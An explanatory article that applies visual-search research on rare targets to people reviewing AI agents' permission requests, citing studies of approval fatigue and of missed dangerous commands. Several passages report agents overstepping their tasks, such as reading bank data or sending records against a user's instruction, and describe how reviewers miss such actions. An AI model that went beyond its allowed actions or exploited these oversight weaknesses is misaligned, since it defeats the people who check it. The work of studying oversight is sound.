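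Exaggerated feedback can even reverse the usual shift towards a stricter criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kunar and others in which people searched mammograms for rare cancers and became too willing to report them after receiving summaries after each block that overstated their misses. But false feedback would be hard to use at work. Lyu and colleagues, who studied the coloured dots, point out that it raises ethical problems and is unlikely to keep working once people know it is unreliable.

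### Announcing the odds before each search

A more honest method is to tell people how likely a target is. In their second experiment, Ishibashi and colleagues showed 15 volunteers one of two symbols before each bag. In a block with an overall prevalence of 20%, one symbol meant a 50% chance of a weapon and the other meant 6%. In a block with 80% prevalence, the chances were 50% and 94%. The volunteers had to learn what the symbols meant, and they learned fairly well. In the 20% block, for example, they estimated the two chances at 46% and 13%.

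People gave up sooner after the symbol for 6% than after the symbol for 50%, and searched longest after the symbol for 94%. But the symbols did not reliably change how many weapons they missed. The only statistically significant change in errors was a small one in false alarms, which were 2.4% after the 50% symbol and 1% after the 6% symbol. Overall prevalence also affected search time. After a symbol that always meant 50%, people searched longer in the 80% block than in the 50% block.

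According to Ishibashi and colleagues, an earlier study by Lau and Huang also found that cues about prevalence changed how long people took to answer "absent", while misses followed the actual prevalence. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that announced odds affect the quitting threshold more than the item criterion.

If so, stopping sooner should still have caused some extra misses. These could easily have gone undetected, because each volunteer saw only about 12 weapons after the 6% symbol. The volunteers may also have saved time mainly by checking fewer of the places where a weapon was unlikely to be.

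### Expecting a target or having seen one like it

People expect rare targets less and also see them less often. Seeing a target repeatedly makes it easier to recognise, whatever a person expects. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, separated the effects of repetition and expectation by alternating between displays with a 95% chance of containing a T and displays with a 5% chance. The sixteen volunteers could therefore learn from experience when to expect a T, and a tone sounded when they made a mistake.

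One group searched for a T of the same colour on both the 95% and the 5% displays. They saw that T often, so only their expectations differed between the two kinds of display. The other group searched for one colour on the 95% displays and another on the 5% displays, so they rarely saw or expected the second colour.

| Change from 95% to 5% displays | Same colour (expectation only) | Different colours (expectation and repetition) |
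|---|---|---|
| Time to answer "absent" | About 5% shorter | About 20% shorter |
| Odds of reporting a target after looking at it | About 63% lower | About 88% lower |
| Time to report a target after first looking at it | No change | About a third longer |
| Time to look at the target | No change | No change |

Errors and the time people took to answer "absent" changed in both groups. Expectation alone made people more likely to look at a target without reporting it, and slightly quicker to give up. On the statistical scale that Godwin and colleagues used, the effect on reporting was about twice as large when repetition differed too, so they suggest that expectation and repetition contribute about equally. With only 16 volunteers, this equal split is a very rough estimate.

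Expectation had a clearer effect on misses here than in the experiments with symbols. Godwin and colleagues had predicted that people would respond more to prevalence they had experienced than to a cue. People saw a preview of the target before each display, so they always knew which colour to look for. This may explain the lack of any effect on how soon they looked at the target.

### Inserting a block of frequent targets

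If experience matters more than announcements, people might find more rare targets after a period in which targets are common. Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and others tested this in the 2007 luggage study. Volunteers did a long search for rare guns and knives without feedback. In the middle of it, the researchers inserted a short block in which half the bags contained a weapon. After each bag in this block, they told the volunteers whether they had been right and circled any weapon in red. Becker and colleagues report that this reduced the low-prevalence effect, and Caruso and colleagues report that the criterion stayed looser when weapons became rare again.

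Feedback appears to be important for this carry-over. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), Wolfe studied decisions about images of skin lesions. According to the blood-cell study, when people got feedback, a block of rare targets made them stricter in the next block, and a block of more common targets made them looser. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next.

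In 2026, Becker and colleagues repeated the luggage method with a T among 12 letters, and compared it with a version that spread out the extra displays. All 102 students completed an ordinary block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, they searched 250 displays of the same kind plus 50 extra ones with feedback. For about half the students, the extra displays came together in the middle of the block, and half of those displays contained a T. For the others, the extra displays, which Becker and colleagues call probe trials, came at random points in the block and all contained a T.

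Both methods helped students find more of the ordinary targets, and neither was clearly better. Both also slowed correct "absent" answers, from an average of 2.76 seconds to 2.99. A higher quitting threshold would be expected to have both effects. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout, so there was no sign of a looser criterion.

### Which targets benefit

The next experiment cast doubt on a simple change in when people stop searching. Becker and colleagues asked 160 students to look for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared on 10% of the ordinary displays. The 50 known targets were either all of one kind, split 80% to 20%, or split evenly.

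The extra displays changed how common each target was across the whole block. For example, if all 50 extra displays contained a T, Ts appeared on 65 of the 200 displays and Os on 15. The table shows each target's overall prevalence and the gain in detection on ordinary displays. The gain is the average improvement divided by the spread in improvement between people.

| Share of the known targets that were of this kind | Prevalence of this target in the whole block | Gain in detection |
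|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Detection improved more for targets that had become more common, and it did not improve for a target that never appeared among the known ones. The figure for 50% is probably a little high compared with the others, because Becker and colleagues averaged both targets for each person, which reduces random variation.

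"Absent" answers slowed again, from 2.67 seconds to 2.82, and the slowdown did not differ significantly with the mix of known targets. If students had searched more of each display, they should have found more Os even when all the known targets were Ts. But response times can't show where students looked, so they might still have searched for longer and spent the extra time on items that looked like a T.

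### What the eye tracker found

Becker and colleagues therefore tracked the eyes of 32 new students. They used the version with an 80/20 split between the two targets and increased the displays to 24 items.

| | Without known targets | With known targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Targets never looked at (search errors) | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Targets looked at but not reported (identification errors) | 14.2% | 11.9% |
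| Items inspected on displays without a target | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Time to answer "absent" | 7.0 seconds | 6.9 seconds |

Students found more targets without taking longer to answer "absent" or reliably inspecting more items. Identification errors (the misses left after subtracting search errors) fell, but the drop was not statistically significant, so there was no clear evidence of a looser item criterion either.

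Better guidance explains most of the improvement. On displays without a target, students' first 12 or so fixations favoured letters that resembled the more frequent known target. If that target was a T, for example, they looked at Ls before Qs. They also found the more frequent target after inspecting fewer items than in the ordinary block.

These averages don't rule out a small change in stopping, because the difference of 0.3 items has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.0. If targets were equally likely to be anywhere, inspecting one more of the 24 items would reveal another 4% or so of the targets, which is not far below the observed fall of 5.3 percentage points in search errors. The best estimate, 0.3 items, would account for only about one percentage point of that fall. Becker and colleagues also suspect that students searched more carefully because they knew someone was tracking their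 eyes, which could have hidden a change in the quitting threshold.

A small change in the item criterion could also have gone undetected. If false alarms started at 1%, a criterion loose enough to raise hits from 68.0% to 75.6% would have raised false alarms only to about 1.8%, or roughly one extra per student in a block with 120 ordinary displays without a target. The identification errors are a more direct test, but each student saw only 30 ordinary targets per block.

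Even so, the experiment shows why slower "absent" answers don't prove a later stopping point. Slower answers seemed to explain the improvement in the first two experiments, but a similar improvement appeared in the eye-tracking experiment without slower answers. Nobody tracked students' eyes in the earlier experiments, so students may not have spent the extra time inspecting more items.

### Does the feedback matter, or just the extra targets?

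In the fourth experiment, 38 of 81 students received no feedback on the known targets, so they could not tell these from ordinary targets. Across both groups, detection of ordinary targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and "absent" answers slowed from 2.71 to 2.84 seconds. Most of the gain came with the more frequent known target, where detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The improvement did not depend significantly on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that known targets work mainly by making people think targets of that kind are more common.

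Feedback may still help a little. The group that received it improved on both kinds of target, while the other group improved only on the more frequent one. People who aren't told that they missed a known target can't learn from the miss that targets are common. The feedback group also found more targets overall, 75.1% compared with 68.0%. Becker and colleagues attribute this to feedback, perhaps through motivation. But the gap did not differ significantly between the block with known targets and the ordinary block, where neither group got feedback, so part of it may reflect differences between the students.

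Many airports already use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted it detected more threats than those that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Detailed performance data are secret, so outside researchers can't easily tell which settings work best.

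The results with Ts and Os suggest that such a system would help most with weapons that resemble the projected ones. This would be a serious limit in airports, where threats vary widely and showing frequent pictures of every kind would be impractical. But the match may not have to be exact, since people improved in 2007 even though the inserted guns and knives were different examples from those in the rest of the search. Becker and colleagues think varied examples might help people look for weapons as a broad category, but they have not tested this.

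## Which mechanism is at work when people quickly approve an AI agent's routine-looking request?

Someone who reviews an AI agent's approval requests, for example to run a command or send a message, is in a similar position to a baggage screener. A harmful action is the rare target. Pressing "approve" is the target-absent response, because the reviewer has found nothing wrong. Approving a harmful action is a miss, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. A reviewer with a stricter item criterion needs more evidence of harm before refusing, so they will look lenient to an observer.

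A reviewer might approve a ten-word command without reading it, but can hardly stop reading it halfway. A plan with 20 steps, or a change to several hundred lines of code, offers many places to stop. Research on visual search suggests that early stopping should cause more of the misses in long requests, and that a strict criterion or a habitual click should cause more of them in short ones. This is an inference, because none of the studies of agents described here varied how often the agent's actions were harmful while keeping everything else the same.

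### Two reviewers who miss about as much

Suppose Ana and Ben review an agent's plans. Some plans contain one harmful step, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the plan. Ana reads 60% of each plan and recognises 90% of the harmful steps she reads. Ben reads 95% of each plan and recognises 60% of the harmful steps he reads. As in visual search, the hit rate is the share read multiplied by the chance of recognising a harmful step that is read, so Ana catches 54% of the harmful plans and Ben catches 57%.

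| Out of 100 harmful plans | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful step never read | 40 | 5 |
| Harmful step read and passed | 6 | 38 |
| All misses | 46 | 43 |
| Misses if they read everything | 10 | 40 |
| Misses if they recognised every harmful step they read | 40 | 5 |

Requiring Ana and Ben to read to the end would cut Ana's misses from 46 to 10 but barely help Ben. Training Ben to treat more steps as suspicious could remove most of his misses, but it would do little for Ana, who mostly misses steps she hasn't seen.

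Ana also refuses more harmless plans. If both tell harmful steps from harmless ones equally well, with a sensitivity (d′) of 3.5 per step, Ana mistakes about 1.3% of the harmless steps she reads for harmful ones. Ben mistakes about 0.06%. When plans have 20 steps, Ana wrongly refuses about 15% of the harmless ones and Ben about 1%. A manager who judged them by how often they objected would probably think Ana read more thoroughly.

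### What would tell them apart

To learn whether its reviewers are more like Ana or Ben, a company could record the measures in the table, which shows what to expect from each of them and from somebody who clicks "approve" out of habit.

| | Stops reading early | Reads on but needs more evidence | Clicks out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval time | Levels off as requests get longer | Keeps rising with length | Short |
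| Scrolling or gaze | Never reaches many harmful steps | Reaches most harmful steps | May reach the harmful step around the time of the click |
| Wrongful refusals when harm becomes rarer | Slightly fewer | Far fewer | Fewer |
| Memory of the harmful step | Seldom | Often | Often, if they saw it |
| Reversals within seconds | Rare | Rare | Common, if the system allows them |

Approval time is the easiest of these measures to collect. At four words a second, a 300-word plan takes 75 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in ten seconds has probably read no more than about 40 words. A ten-word command takes only two and a half seconds to read at that speed, so a quick approval shows very little about whether the reviewer read it. Long times are ambiguous too, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

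Someone can scroll to the end of a plan without reading it, and an eye tracker can't show whether they understood it. A memory test can miss steps that a person did read, because they may dismiss a dull step and forget it a minute later. Researchers could ask reviewers to pick out the harmful step from a list that included steps the plan never contained, which would show how much of the apparent memory was guesswork.

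Approvals that people quickly reverse would be the kind of mistake that Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers corrected, where they noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. To count these reversals, an agent would have to wait a few seconds before acting on an approval, so that people had time to take it back.

### Where checking broke down

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from programming. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people who knew some Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into a file. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but had a hidden defect. Participants had to run the check before submitting the code, and the instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

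One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. The researchers traced how far participants got with each of them. The other 43 ended as follows:

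| Furthest point reached | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. They had the evidence in front of them and passed over it in only five. This looks more like Ana's problem than Ben's. But a participant who made only general checks may still have read the faulty line and thought it was fine, which would be an identification error. The researchers recorded gaze but didn't report whether participants looked at that line.

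Stopping sooner also doesn't describe some of these failures well. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check. Many did not know what to test. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. In visual search terms, these groups differed in guidance or sensitivity, and neither a longer search nor a looser criterion would fully make up for that difference.

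Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This fits early stopping, but finding a defect also adds the work of correcting and retesting the code. The difference in total time is therefore larger than any difference in how long they searched.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, then did three more. They improved in two ways, which the earlier formula can separate if "share inspected" means the share of defects for which they produced revealing evidence.

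| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Produced revealing evidence | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect when they had the evidence | 73% | 95% |
| Recognised the defect overall | 31% | 54% |

Participants would have recognised 42% of the defects in the second round if only the first figure had improved, and 40% if only the second had. The two changes therefore contributed about equally. The numbers are small, though. Participants failed to recognise the evidence four times out of 15 in the first round and once out of 20 in the second. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

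A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its check, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Chun and Wolfe's model also predicts that effort rises after a known miss and then declines, but it predicts a gradual decline, and this one was abrupt. The lower figure came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

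Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so the experiment can't show what happens when defects are rare. But participants were often confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 hidden defects they failed to fix.

### When the mix of cases changes

Some AI systems handle easy cases themselves and pass the difficult ones to a person, which can leave the person with far more of one kind of case than another. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this imbalance affects people's judgement. In the study, 226 people saw 150 pictures of galaxies that an AI system had passed on, and judged whether each galaxy was smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pictures, depending on the group. Participants got no feedback on whether their answers were right.

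People recognised 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they made up half the pictures and 62% when they were common, which is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. Each picture showed a single galaxy, so people had little to search, and the change must have come mainly from how they judged what they saw.

Pesenti and colleagues think people expected a more even mix and adjusted their answers to match. Where 90% of the galaxies were smooth, the published accuracy figures imply that people answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. People in the uneven groups were also more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones. The coloured-dot experiments without feedback had a similar result.

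Someone reviewing an agent's requests probably doesn't expect half of them to be harmful, so the pull towards an even mix should be much weaker, though this too is an inference. A reviewer who saw only requests flagged as suspicious by an automatic filter might be more like the people judging galaxies.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the usual pattern in labelling, with people missing more targets and raising fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. In one experiment they missed more than half at 10% prevalence, and combining several people's answers did not lower the miss rate. If three people each miss 60% of targets independently, a majority vote misses 65%. A company that added reviewers would do better to let any one of them block an action, which in this example would reduce the misses to 22% but cause more wrongful refusals.

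### Commands that fit on one line

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these requests, which it takes as a sign that many people click without thinking. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

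You can't tell which mechanism is at work from an approval rate alone. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who catches every harmful request and refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones will approve 97% of all requests, and so will a reviewer who catches no harmful requests and refuses 3% of the harmless ones.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured misses directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work with the agent in an environment made for the study. During each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the firm was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in their approvals. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

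An automatic filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including all but six of those that testers refused. Most of the commands were evidently recognisable as dangerous, so the testers' misses can't have come mainly from a lack of evidence. Testers also had little to search. This leaves three likely explanations: testers didn't read the command, they read it and didn't think it worth refusing, or they pressed "approve" before taking it in. Anthropic published no approval times, gaze records or reversals that could distinguish between them.

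Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Either mechanism could cause this drop, because a person who keeps seeing harmless requests might become stricter about what counts as dangerous or might stop reading. Tiredness could also cause it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 or more requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

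Rarity learned during the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers already approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on. They may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work. They also had less reason to worry than people working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most requests with the automatic filter. It did not say how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their criterion from the published results.

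Users react very differently when Claude Code presents whole plans, rejecting 39% of them. People may look harder at plans because they often find something to change, as research on prevalence would predict. But users can also reject a sensible plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rejection rates don't measure the same thing.

### Everyday requests, from travel insurance to private messages

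In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recorded both kinds of error. People who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Each request was a short description in plain language.

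The 34 people who decided on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones, while about 94% of the necessary actions went ahead. These figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion (c) of about 0.66. With seven excessive actions in 18, the criterion that minimizes errors at this sensitivity is about 0.25. So people leaned towards approval more than the mix of actions justified, unless they thought wrongly refusing a necessary action was worse than approving an excessive one.

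They spent about eight seconds on each decision, long enough to read a short description, so the misses probably came more from judgement than from unread text. But people may have disagreed with Yan about which actions went too far. When the assistant asked to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of them agreed. Without that action, the share of excessive actions they approved falls from 40% to 32%.

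Two other groups had different systems. In one, an AI model let some necessary actions through and passed the rest to the user. In the other, users set general rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and mostly chose to be asked each time. Both systems reduced the number of harmless requests that people saw, so excessive actions made up a larger share of the requests:

| | Share of requests that went too far | Share of those that people approved |
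|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 39% | 40% |
| AI model handles some actions | 70% | 46% |
| User's rules handle some actions | 52% | 67% |

People did not approve fewer excessive actions when these were more common, although they should have if rarity had been the main influence. This is weak evidence against a prevalence effect, because the systems differed in other ways and, in the last group, users' own rules determined which requests they saw. People searching luggage also seem to need several dozen trials to form a sense of prevalence, and here nobody saw more than 18 requests.

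### When the evidence is somewhere else

An agent's request can be dangerous without looking dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and files, gives the example of a command to run a setup script and points out that approving the command also approves whatever code is in the script. A reviewer could read every word of the request with a loose criterion and still have no reason to refuse.

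*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies full invoice records into a file and asks to send it. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so only the earlier steps reveal that the request breaks the user's instruction.

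Eighty people each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. One group saw a short description, and another also saw the exact details of the action. Two more groups also got the user's original instructions and the history of earlier steps. The third group saw this information as a chronological log, and the fourth saw it as a statement of what the action would do, linked to the relevant steps. In the table, refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit.

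| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Typical time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Details, instructions and log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds | 1.8 | 0.19 |

People became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones as they saw more of the evidence. Their measured criterion also fell, even though half the requests were unsafe in every group. The criterion may have been higher with the short description because that description often gave people no evidence to judge. This is a simpler explanation than that it made them demand more evidence, which the criterion alone might suggest.

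The last two groups had the same facts, so the difference between them comes from how easy those facts were to find and connect. People who saw the consequence stated approved fewer unsafe requests and took less time. They may have missed less of the history or understood it better. The adjusted difference in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the advantage is uncertain.

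Some unsafe requests were recognisable from the action alone, for instance because the recipient was forbidden. People with the log still approved 10 of these 40 requests, and people who saw the consequence stated approved 7 of 40. Missing evidence can't explain those approvals, but Hossain and colleagues did not track what people read, so we can't tell which approvals came from stopping early and which from lenient judgement.

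### Reading long plans and code

Longer requests create more opportunity for early stopping, but most evidence from real work records only the outcome. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 in their earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

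Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than a reasoned increase in trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But someone who approves a change usually has fewer objections to write down, so the two trends are partly the same thing. The agents' code may also have improved. The researchers had no measure of missed defects, so they could not show that reviewers were making more mistakes.

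Review times don't show which mechanism is at work either. The typical wait between when a change was proposed and when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the change probably spent most of that time in a queue. A record of how long each reviewer had the code open would be more useful.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. People wrote all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated for some reviewers and not for others. Reviewers looked at a passage for longer when it had the label. On one 25-line passage, they spent about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%.

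The size of the reviewers' eye movements did not change, which the researchers take to mean that the reviewers scanned the code no more closely. Some reviewers believed they had been more thorough, which is a reason to be careful with surveys about reading habits. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether reviewers found them. Doing so would have let them count how many faults reviewers never looked at and how many they looked at but let through.

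Such counts could be made outside a laboratory. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) provides direct evidence of a shortened search in a different AI-assisted task. People looked for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds, while a simulated AI system reported whether it had found a fault and sometimes marked where. When the mark was in the wrong place, people spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often.

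A passed test or a reassuring summary might make a reviewer stop in the same way. Several of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants treated a passed check as proof that the code was right. After three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps, but that combining the steps into summaries could hide the errors. A shorter request is easier to read to the end, but this helps only if it still includes the harmful step.

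### What reviewers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time.

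Skimming a request resembles ending a search early, and approving by default may mean not reading it at all. But people who skim may still choose what to check. About 32% said they checked the file named in the request, and 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is like guidance in visual search, which directs attention to the places most likely to contain a target. It should help reviewers catch many obvious dangers, but they could still miss a harmful action that looks like ordinary reading or testing.

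*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a similar finding from interviews with 17 developers, who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

Research on older kinds of security prompt also suggests that people often don't read them. According to Hossain and colleagues, few users pay attention to or understand the permission screens they see when installing an app, and people tend to accept consent forms that look familiar. Salerno and colleagues cite evidence that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. These findings fit early stopping better than a stricter criterion, since a person has to take in a warning before deciding that it isn't serious. But people may ignore a prompt for reasons other than the rarity of real danger, such as not understanding it or not being able to use the app if they refuse.

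### Mistakes that never come back

Someone who approves an agent's request may never find out that it leaked a password or deleted the wrong records. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer misses half of these, and one miss in ten is later discovered. A reviewer who handles 100 requests a day will learn of one mistake in every 20,000 requests, or one every 200 working days.

In Chun and Wolfe's model, only a known miss makes a searcher more thorough. If the same is true of approvals, reviewers who rarely learn of their misses should drift towards reading less. The change in their item criterion is harder to predict, because a lack of feedback has weakened the usual shift in some experiments and reversed it in others.

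The missing feedback also makes the mechanism hard to study in the workplace. A company can count approvals and refusals, but unless it knows which approvals were misses, it can't tell whether people didn't read those requests or read them and misjudged them. Planted requests, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answer.

### Choosing not to check

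Some people who approve a harmful request have read enough of it and judged it correctly. They may have seen that a command would delete a folder and not minded, because the agent was working on a copy. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 57% were more willing when they trusted the tool or the company behind it. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the experimental tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

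Trust and low stakes can still affect the search. A person who thinks an agent almost never makes mistakes has a reason both to stop reading sooner and to want stronger evidence of harm. Trust would then explain why a threshold changed, but not whether it was the threshold for ending the search or the one for judging something harmful. Asking reviewers afterwards could help, because someone who says "I saw that and thought it was fine" has made a different decision from someone who says "I didn't know that was in there". However, people may misremember or not want to admit that they didn't read a request.

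Other users choose not to see requests at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of its 290 reports. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. These users decided once about thousands of future actions, so reading time, gaze records and criteria can't explain why a particular harmful action went through.

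An approval system can also treat inaction as consent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people supervised an agent by watching recordings of its work. They approved its actions by letting the video continue and had to step in to object. Nobody could approve an action by clicking out of habit, but a person whose mind had wandered would approve everything. A miss in such a system could come from an unseen action, a lenient judgement or a lapse of attention, and the record of approvals would look the same in each case.
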